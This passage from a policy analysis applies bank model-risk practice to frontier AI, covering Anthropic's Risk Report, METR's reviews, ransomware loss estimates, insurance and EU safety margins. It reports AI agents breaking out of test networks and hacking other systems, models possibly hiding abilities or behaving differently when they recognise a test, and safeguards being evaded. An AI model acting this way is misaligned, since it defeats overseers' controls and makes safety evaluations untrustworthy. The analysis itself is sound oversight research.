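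Limits on use carry over just as easily. A developer that has tested Model X only on short tasks can restrict it to short tasks. It can also withhold access to production systems until reviewers have examined the model with that access. Under SR 11-7, Model X would need further review when it moved from writing code to answering customers, because reviewers may learn little about one use from evidence about another. Refusing to approve a model is harder for a developer than for a bank. A bank can usually keep using its old risk model for a few months, but a developer that holds back its best AI model may lose customers to a rival. The person with the power to suspend Model X therefore needs protection from the managers who want it running.

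### A theory of why the system works

Conceptual soundness is much harder to transfer to AI. A bank's reviewers can examine the credit formula because it rests on Merton's theory of why companies default. They can ask whether asset values follow the bell curve and what happens if they do not. An AI developer can describe how it trained a model, but nobody can derive from that description how the model will behave in a new situation.

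SR 26-2 contains a partial substitute. It accepts that, for some risk models, evaluating the theory may be less practical than comparing the model with other risk models or using interpretability measures, which help explain why a system gives a particular result. The agencies wrote this for simpler systems and excluded generative AI. For frontier AI, interpretability can help a reviewer question an explanation, but it does not yet provide the kind of theory that Merton provided for loans.

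Some safeguards around an AI model do rest on a clear theory. An engineer can explain why a computer with no network connection can't send a message to another company, and what would make that explanation wrong. Reviewers could therefore grade each part of a safety assessment separately, and apply tighter limits where it depends on the model's own behavior than where it depends on a physical barrier.

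Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives reviewers an argument they can break down in this way. Its section on misalignment (AI models acting on aims their developer did not intend) is a chain of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about. The company supports the latter claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a study of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour.

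Four lines of evidence provide less reassurance if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each would miss a badly misaligned AI model 30% of the time. All four would miss it in about 0.8% of cases (0.3⁴) if their errors were independent, but in 30% if one shared mistake caused all the errors. One possible shared cause is that AI models can behave differently when they recognize a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment. Nobody knows the true miss rate, but a reviewer can still ask which lines of evidence depend on the same assumption.

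### Monitoring and outcomes

The checks that banks make while a risk model is in use suit AI developers well. *Process verification*, which confirms that each part works as designed, would have included checking whether Anthropic's test environments were disconnected from the internet. Developers could also count overrides, where engineers approve actions that a monitor has blocked. Frequent overrides may mean that the monitor raises too many false alarms or that the engineers have stopped reading its warnings. A reviewer can check a sample of the approvals to find out which.

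A developer has plenty of minor outcomes to use in outcomes analysis. Suppose it expects a filter to stop 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and testers send 1,000 new requests of the same kind. If the estimate is right, about 10 should get through. If 25 do, the developer should reject the estimate, because a filter that stopped 99% would let 25 or more through in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. The developer can run this back-test every week without estimating how much damage a successful attack would cause.

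Results are less clear when the events are rare. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that such incidents are uncommon, but weaker evidence that there are no more. With only four known incidents to test it on, a search that caught half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic was also using Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, so a blind spot in the model could affect both the behaviour and the review.

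None of this back-tests the most important claim, that a catastrophe is unlikely. SR 11-7 addressed a milder version of this problem when it told banks not to substitute early-warning measures for real outcomes. A bank can wait a few years for those outcomes, but an AI developer can't wait for a catastrophe to test its estimate. The honest course is to report the estimate as unvalidated to the people making the decision and keep the compensating controls in place.

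### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, has given Anthropic something close to effective challenge. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the chain of eight claims. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the AI models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

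METR was more critical of the evidence than of the conclusion, as a good bank reviewer would be when the evidence is weak. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even though METR agreed with the conclusion, Anthropic can't simply apply it to the next, stronger model, because it depends on the current model's limited capabilities.

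METR's access to non-public material has varied. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what it received for an earlier report on the risk that AI models would speed up research and development: five passages withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) concluded in May that this report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. For the August report, METR saw extensive non-public data on the same subject. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

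Readers can't fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this because METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to reveal whether important evidence was missing. Better access improves a review but doesn't supply the missing theory. Even with the evidence, METR's researchers and Anthropic's own were uncertain how to interpret much of it.

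By the standards of SR 11-7, METR is strong on competence and reasonably strong on incentives. It does not build the AI models it reviews, and it has other companies to work with. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal AI models. But METR still needs the companies' goodwill. It discloses that they give it access and free use of their AI models, and Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, a reviewer that hopes to be invited back may soften its wording without being asked.

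METR has much less influence than a bank's validation staff. It could not delay an AI model, restrict its use or order Anthropic to improve its monitoring. The October review also appeared three months after the date it assessed, whereas SR 11-7 called for validation before first use. METR can publish its criticism, which has some force. After METR's critical verdict in May, Anthropic's August report announced changes to its threshold for AI research and development and to its rules on redaction and review, though the timing alone does not show that METR caused them. The review process more clearly made a difference when Anthropic found the transcripts containing the fourth break-in while gathering records to share with METR.

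### Auditors under the White House timetable

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made commitments to the White House that may put reviewers in a stronger position. The companies' internal safety teams would correspond to a bank's validation staff, and the outside auditors to the people who check that validation is working.

The auditors are due by 31 December 2026, but the minimum standards for internal controls that they are supposed to apply are not due until 31 January 2027. They could usefully spend January making an inventory of AI models, test environments and monitors, which needs no agreed standard. If they help write the standards instead, they will later be judging their own work. For the same reason, SR 11-7 barred internal auditors who carried out validation from assessing the overall system.

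The companies will also hire the auditors themselves. Banks pay their reviewers too, but a government examiner can read the reviews and ask why the bank ignored one. Since the White House commitments are voluntary, most of the auditors' influence would have to come from the companies. An audit contract could require the company to answer every serious finding in writing by a fixed date and to refer unresolved ones to the planned independent board committee. The committee could then hold back a deployment, which METR could not do, but only if the company had given it that power.

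## How far losses from frontier AI can be measured

Anyone who sets a capital requirement or an insurance premium for AI needs an estimate of the losses it could cause, whereas an auditor can check whether a developer's monitor works without knowing what an accident would cost. The most detailed attempts to estimate losses cover cyberattacks, because criminals were doing measurable damage long before AI could help them.

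### A risk model for ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of cyberattacks, from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state. The work was led by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risk. One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees, in which a gang steals a firm's data, encrypts its computers and demands money. Without AI, the calculation is:

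gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × cost per success

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Gangs don't publish accounts, so the researchers had to estimate each number. Their estimate of ten gangs starts from about 700 that rent ransomware from larger suppliers. They assumed that 200 of these had the right size and skill, and that 40% of the 200 targeted firms of this size. Of those, they assumed that 40% both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the gangs that did both broke in through flaws in public-facing software. The 40% figure for stealing and encrypting data came from one of several sources, and the others ranged from about 30% to 96%. Using 96% would raise the estimate to 22 gangs and more than double the annual loss.

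The figure of 200 attempts a year is also a compromise between two estimates: 150, based on the gang's working hours, and 350, worked back from known successes.

The success rate is the product of nine probabilities, one for each step of the attack, assuming the earlier steps worked. The researchers put the chance of getting into the network at 60%, of running malicious code at 50%, of gaining administrator rights at 70%, and so on until the gang encrypts the data. Small errors compound quickly over nine steps. If every probability were a tenth lower (54% instead of 60%, for example), the success rate would fall to 2.5% and the annual loss to about $40 million.

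The cost per successful attack is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is around $550,000. The researchers could check the ransom figure against outside data. Scaled up to all gangs, it comes to about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an industry estimate of $813 million for all ransoms paid in 2024. But ransoms are only a fifth of the cost per attack, and the check doesn't cover recovery costs.

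### What AI adds to the estimate

The researchers then asked experts to estimate the inputs again, assuming the gang had an AI model that could solve a particular hacking task. The tasks came from two public benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws that companies had paid people to find). Each estimate is therefore tied to a test result rather than a date, so a developer with a new AI model could look up its score and read off the estimated loss.

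Of 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine took part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each of them, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five kinds of specialist. They also ran these simulated experts on the small-firm scenario, with the following results:

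| AI available to the gangs | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high estimate is about 200 times the low one in the first row and about 100 times in the second. The $103 million isn't comparable to the figure without AI, though they look the same, because one is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the other is a product of best guesses. When the researchers compared averages, they found that AI increased the expected loss.

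The human experts predicted much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. They mostly agreed with the simulated experts about the chance of success at each step, but thought AI would have a greater effect on the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage. The figures in the table may therefore be too low. But they assume that gangs can get around an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their own tools, and both assumptions would push the estimates up.

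In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that it would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those estimated without AI. Cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its average, so at least part of the reduction comes from the way the estimates were made.

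A regulator could not use this table as value at risk, even if it were perfect, because its ranges describe uncertainty about the average annual loss, while value at risk describes the loss in a very bad year. Even if everyone agreed that the average was $102 million, a single piece of self-spreading ransomware could still hit thousands of firms and cost billions. Murray and colleagues think such extremes need separate modelling, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

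### Why the experts disagreed

An earlier pilot looked at one step of an attack, the creation and use of malware against a large company. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, told experts that a criminal group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI. The experts then saw five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, estimated the group's chance of success if its AI model could solve that task but nothing harder.

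On the easiest task, the experts' final estimates were all within five percentage points of the 25% baseline. The hardest task took the fastest human team five and a half hours. Three experts in one discussion group estimated a 70% to 75% chance of success if an AI model could solve that task, while two in the other group estimated 38%. With everything else unchanged, the first group's estimates imply about twice as much damage as the second's.

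Both groups had read the same description of the task but disagreed about what the benchmark score means, so a more accurate score would not have settled the argument. The first group thought that many gangs have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that a real attack involves many connected problems that a self-contained puzzle leaves out. Experts talked only to others in their own group, which may have increased the disagreement. Five people are also too few to tell which view is more common.

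Murray and colleagues recommend gathering more direct evidence, for example through uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI. These studies could replace some of the guesses about ordinary criminals. But nobody can run a realistic study of state hackers attacking a defence contractor, and uplift studies can only test AI models that already exist.

### What incident databases count

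Incident records could in principle replace some expert judgement. Two of the best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which define an incident differently, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. The database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the monitor requires actual harm and lists events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards. If an AI agent almost deletes a hospital's records, the event is an incident in the database and a hazard in the monitor. Some entries don't describe a single event, because they come from articles about a general pattern or a possible weakness.

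Most of the data on AI incidents comes from the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to US investors, warns that this over-represents large companies in English-speaking countries. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, though the main comparison excluded it because it did not file with the US securities regulator. Famous companies have more users and attract more reporters, so OpenAI's count does not show that its AI models are especially dangerous. The study also could not observe what any incident cost, so its data cannot be used to calculate total losses.

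Incident reports can easily miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that someone can report. One product can also generate many reports, and an analyst who treated 50 reports about the same chatbot as 50 independent losses would be much too confident in the result.

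To turn counts into rates, analysts also need to know how often people used the system without trouble. Ten failures in 1,000 uses are more alarming than ten in 10 million. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests getting this information from the companies that run AI systems, including records of errors caught before they did harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have much fuller data than the public databases, and the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents gives regulators some of it. Regulators will still need common categories to combine the reports, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists such categories among the requirements for finding wider trends.

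Better reporting would improve estimates of how often incidents happen much more than estimates of how bad the worst ones could be. Aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses, which people use to estimate how often planes come too close. They already have a good idea of how much harm a collision would do, because each aircraft carries a known number of people. An AI agent that escapes from a test network might reach an unused server or the controls of a power station. The escapes of summer 2026 help to estimate how often isolation fails, but they provide very little information about the most harmful system an agent could reach next time.

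### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers lack the same data, and many have responded by refusing to cover AI losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has produced clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has its own exclusion.

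Other insurers sell cover for particular failures. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured customers against model drift, in which an AI model loses accuracy because the world has changed since it was trained. Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, has covered false outputs and other AI liability since April 2025. Coalition covers some deepfake incidents, and Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC focus on intellectual property and professional errors. Drift is unusually easy to price because an insurer can test a model for it before selling the policy and measure the model's accuracy afterwards.

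Many older insurance policies don't mention AI. If a clerk transfers $2 million because of a faked video of the chief executive, the company might claim under its crime policy, and the insurer might not have considered that risk when it set the premium. Insurers call this silent exposure. They had a similar problem with cyberattacks until Lloyd's required property policies to state whether they covered such attacks.

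The comparison records what insurers publicly claim to cover, not how much they would pay, so a policy with a limit of $1 million would count the same as one with a limit of $100 million. Trout notes that limits on individual claims are usually far below a policy's overall limit, and that policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophes from advanced AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, as they have with cybercrime.

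### Capital for disasters with little data

Insurance regulators can set capital for disasters with few precedents by specifying a scenario. The EU's Solvency II rules are generally designed to give insurers enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. For large fires, however, the standard formula uses a fixed scenario instead of an estimated loss distribution. The insurer finds the 200-metre-radius circle in which it insures the most property and assumes that everything inside is destroyed. Lloyd's also makes its insurers estimate their losses in set disaster scenarios, including cyberattacks.

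A similar rule for AI could group customers by the AI model they depend on. If an insurer had 400 customers using the same model, each with a policy limit of $5 million, it would have to assume that all 400 claimed in full, at a cost of $2 billion. The insurer would need only its customer list, the policy limits and the name of each customer's AI supplier, not an estimate of how often AI models fail. A supervisor might think the assumption too harsh and use half the limits, but choosing that fraction would again take evidence or judgement.

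This works because the contract caps what the insurer can lose. If the shared failure caused $50 billion of damage, the insurer would still owe only $2 billion. An AI developer has no such limits to add up.

### What central banks measure

Frontier AI reduces the skill, time and resources needed for a sophisticated cyberattack, according to *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the ransomware calculation, lower skill requirements would mean more gangs, and faster work would mean more attempts. But Yong also expects defenders to find flaws and respond to attacks faster, so the chance of success could rise or fall. Determining which, let alone by how much, requires data from both attackers and defenders.

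The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers increase operational risk. One successful attack on a shared supplier could hit hundreds of firms, but the ransomware calculation counts victims one at a time. The review also tracks AI companies' borrowing and valuations, which appear in accounts and market prices. For cyber risk, central banks have run surveys and recovery tests that measure firms' expectations and readiness. The results are useful to a supervisor, but they can't be used to calculate an annual loss.

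### Four kinds of harm

How well a loss can be measured depends on whether it has happened before and whether someone can observe both failures and successes.

| Harm | What people can measure now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent operational errors | Errors, uses and costs in companies' own records | Errors that nobody notices |
| Cyber losses | Past attacks and their costs; AI models' hacking skills | How much damage AI adds; the size of very rare attacks |
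| Misuse for mass harm | What help AI models give in tests | How many people would try, and how many would succeed |
| Loss of control | Behaviour in tests; minor incidents | An agreed chain of events, and any past case to check it against |

A company can estimate its operational errors fairly well. Suppose its AI agent handles 500,000 refunds a month, and checks on a random sample show that it overpays on 0.2% of them by an average of $40. The expected loss is $40,000 a month. After a year, the company would also know how much the figure varies, as long as it kept the same AI model and the same rules for refunds.

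Cyber losses are harder to attribute to AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes an attacker whose AI system scanned thousands of remote-access points, broke into company networks and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. Investigators can add up the demands, but they can't observe how much the attacker would have extorted without AI.

The ransomware method starts with the number of attackers before AI and multiplies it by the effect of AI. This is a problem for misuse for mass harm, where the starting number may be zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If none do so today, the method predicts no attackers however large the effect of AI, so researchers would have to guess the number of future attackers directly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a review of the evidence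 on different AI risks, finds that knowledge of catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts directly about the chance of catastrophes, such as events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. For 18 of 24 types of risk, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 was above 10% if current practices continued. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, with a 95% range of 16.9% to 26.4%. The range is fairly narrow because it describes the average opinion of a large panel, and the experts could all be wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues present the results as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

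The result of a bank-style formula would depend heavily on such numbers. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, so a formula based on the one-in-1,000-year loss would have to cover the catastrophe, which would mean more than $100 billion if the harm were financial. Saeri and colleagues also cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That is about one in 2,500 a year, too rare to be included in the formula. The two groups answered different questions, so their estimates do not conflict.

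Probabilities for loss of control are even less tied to observations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a 75% chance of catastrophe during 18 months of unrestrained AI progress, and 40% if a government caps the risk that outside assessors find at each company. Its alternative figures are 25% and 10%. The paper took the first pair from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that they describe a scenario and don't estimate the risk. They can help to compare policies within that scenario, but a regulator who used them to set capital requirements would be basing those requirements on an assumption.

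### Do rough estimates still help?

One objection is that AI changes faster than useful loss data can build up. The best AI models solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025 and, by that autumn, more than half of the tasks tested. The loss statistics in the ransomware calculation mostly covered the previous two or three years. They also change a lot for reasons other than AI. In one survey the researchers used, the average cost of recovering from an attack fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls scarce data and rapid change major problems for cyber risk models in general.

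Linking estimates to test scores partly solves this, because a new AI model only requires a new score. But once models solve the hardest task, the test can't measure further gains. Researchers would then need harder tests and another round of expert estimates, which takes weeks or months. Yong's account of AI that carries out complex attacks by itself suggests that the second row of the ransomware table already describes the present better than the first.

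The usual reply is that people have to make decisions anyway, and rough numbers are better than none. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that thresholds should be quantitative even when they are uncertain, because otherwise nobody can tell how close they are to crossing one. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. A critic who thinks $102 million is too low can point to the 40% figure for gangs that both steal and encrypt data, and replace it with a better one.

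The precision needed depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the ransomware losses in the table by 20%. With the AI of late 2025, the estimates of those losses run from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, so the safeguard would save between $1.8 million and $350 million a year. If it cost $1 million a year, it would be worth buying even at the lowest estimate. If it cost $10 million, it would be worth buying only if annual losses were above $50 million, which is well inside the range of estimates. A regulator setting a reserve has a much harder problem, because the reserve has to be a particular amount and the estimates vary so widely.

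Murray and colleagues suggest using their results mainly for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend against first. This is more reasonable than relying on the exact amounts, but comparisons can also be wrong. An agency that ranked the nine scenarios by how much the AI of late 2025 adds to the damage would put espionage near the bottom, partly because the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow. Human experts have estimated AI's effect in only one of the scenarios, so it isn't clear whether the ranking would stay the same if they estimated the other eight.

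## Safety margins in current AI rules and company policies

European rules already call for a capability buffer, which doesn't depend on loss estimates. Developers have tried several versions of their own since 2023.

### The European Code of Practice

In the EU AI Act, "systemic risks" are dangers large enough to affect the European public or market as a whole. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to assess and reduce them. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Mehta's imaginary Model X would use 30 times that much compute.

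A provider that follows the chapter always considers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it divides capability into measurable tiers, including at least one that its AI model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. When it makes that decision, it must add a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for errors and changes in three places:

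| What could be wrong or change | The Code's example | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| The danger itself | Capabilities improve after the assessment | The developer gives the AI model new tools |
| The assessment | Testers fail to draw out everything the AI model can do | A user later finds a better prompt |
| The safeguards | Somebody gets around them or switches them off | A new jailbreak spreads online |

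The Code also tells providers to consider how accurate similar assessments were in the past. This is similar to a bank's outcomes analysis. A developer could do it by comparing the scores it reported at release with the best scores anyone achieved with the same model six months later.

If the risk is unacceptable, or looks likely to become so soon, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the AI model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards and assess the risk again.

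The Code doesn't specify the margin's size, its unit or how to combine the three kinds of uncertainty. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reads the chapter as requiring providers to quantify the margin, but a provider could argue that a written explanation is enough. Providers also choose how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they must define their criteria in advance, so that they can't loosen them when a release is due. This helps, but a provider can still revise its framework if it explains the change.

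### How the Commission can enforce it

The Code is voluntary. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way for a provider to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A provider that doesn't sign must find another way to meet its legal duties to assess and reduce risk.

The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate an AI model, require safeguards, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission may therefore challenge a safety margin it thinks is too small, but it has no standard figure to compare it with. It would have to argue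 from the provider's own evidence, much as a bank supervisor does under Pillar 2.

It isn't settled how far these powers apply before an AI model goes on sale. In October 2026 Euronews reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Next Web added that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the tests in which the companies' agents hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

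The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it never intended a real-world test. The Commission could answer that the agent reached real companies anyway, and that the exclusion is irrelevant if the model was already on sale. If developers win this argument, the safety margin will mostly constrain releases, even though some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Under the Code, however, providers also apply the margin to decisions about development.

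### Compute buffers and early warnings

In the 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, Anthropic tried to quantify its safety margin in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests so that an AI model would fail them at one-sixth of the effective compute that would cause real concern.

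Suppose the danger level is 6 units of effective compute, so the tests should give a warning at 1 unit. A model at 0.99 units passes. By the next test, after a fourfold increase, it has reached 3.96 units and fails, but is still about a third below the danger level. The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely while testers worked. If the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would then pause.

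The arithmetic is sound, but Anthropic could not know where the 6 units were, because it would have had to predict the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous before any model had become dangerous. Capability might also jump, or rise through better prompts and tools without more training, which is presumably why Anthropic added the three-month limit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses informal forecasts of how much results might improve before the next full round of tests, in place of the earlier sixfold buffer. Anthropic could also apply stronger safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. It did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons.

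Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready for the next level. Version 3.0 no longer contained that promise in its old form. Anthropic said test results had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with outside review.

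The risk reports let Anthropic weigh more evidence than a single score, which makes sense when the score is ambiguous. But the reports are harder to check. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had tested after a fourfold increase in compute, whereas a reviewer like METR needs weeks to judge whether a long argument is good enough.

Google DeepMind kept an explicit early warning in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which an AI model could cause severe harm without stronger protections, and sets an alert threshold below each one. The threshold is meant to trigger an alert if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks in 2025. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but began further testing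 and sped up work on safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds and no separate alert. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI has still applied safeguards in a doubtful case. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and applied the matching safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

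At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, insiders decide whether to release a model, and neither company's framework gives an outsider a veto. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee can reverse their decision. At Google DeepMind, the company's own governance bodies make the decision and must find the safety argument adequate.

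It also matters who prepares the safety evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. A reorganization would not necessarily weaken the assessments, but a bank supervisor would want to know whether the assessors could still object to a launch.

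In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also revising its framework after an AI model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### A worked threshold

Suppose a developer promises to stop deployment if its AI model scores 50% on a test of dangerous capability. The test could be an uplift study of the kind described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in which novices work through a simulated biological attack. The score could be the share of key steps that novices complete with the model's help. The model scores 35%, which looks comfortably below the limit.

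Better prompting has raised scores by up to 10 points in the past, and the developer expects 8 points of growth before the next test. The cautious figure is:

35% + 10 + 8 = 53%

The model therefore fails, and the developer has to hold it back or strengthen its safeguards. The four numbers come from quite different kinds of evidence:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 35% | Measured |
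| Gain from better prompting | 10 points | Measured on earlier AI models; the developer judges that this one will respond similarly |
| Growth before the next test | 8 points | Judged from past trends |
| Stopping point | 50% | Judged, because no record links scores to real attacks |

The measured score is also uncertain. If it comes from 200 independent attempts, its 95% confidence interval is about 6.6 points either way. Adding those 6.6 points to the cautious figure would raise it to almost 60%. A developer could reasonably object that all the worst cases are very unlikely to occur together. If the developer left out the 6.6 points and used an average prompting gain of, say, 4 points instead of the maximum of 10, the figure would be 47% and the model would pass.

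The growth allowance is the easiest number to dispute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its general capability index grew almost twice as fast in the past two years as in the two years before, after the pace increased by 90% in April 2024. If the 8 points reflect the faster pace, a forecast based on the older trend would have allowed only about 4.2 points, and the total would have been 49.2%, just below the stopping point. A general index may also be a poor guide to one dangerous skill, which could improve suddenly when a model learns the last difficult step.

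A developer that fails by 3 points has an incentive to lower its growth forecast so that it passes. Banks short of capital similarly tended to underestimate their risks. The developer should therefore set both the allowances and the stopping point before it sees the score. An evaluator could track past forecasts and raise the growth allowance if they were usually too low.

The developer has better ways to pass. Testing twice as often would cut the growth allowance to about 4 points if progress is steady, bringing the total to 49%. The developer could also pay specialists to search harder for good prompts. If they raised the score only to 38% and thought a further 2 points possible, the new total would be 48%. The measured score would be higher but the margin smaller, because the developer would know more about the model. However, the developer would benefit from a weak search as well as a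 thorough one, so the regulator would need to check how hard the specialists had tried.

The sum leaves out the effectiveness of safeguards, which the Code also requires the margin to cover. Suppose the developer releases the failed model with a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests in tests. If attackers adapt and the filter stops only 95%, five times as many dangerous requests will get through. The developer needs a separate margin for this, because points on a capability test and percentages of blocked requests measure different things.

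The developer can do these calculations and apply the margin without knowing how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, though that information would help it choose a better stopping point than 50%.

### The release OpenAI shelved

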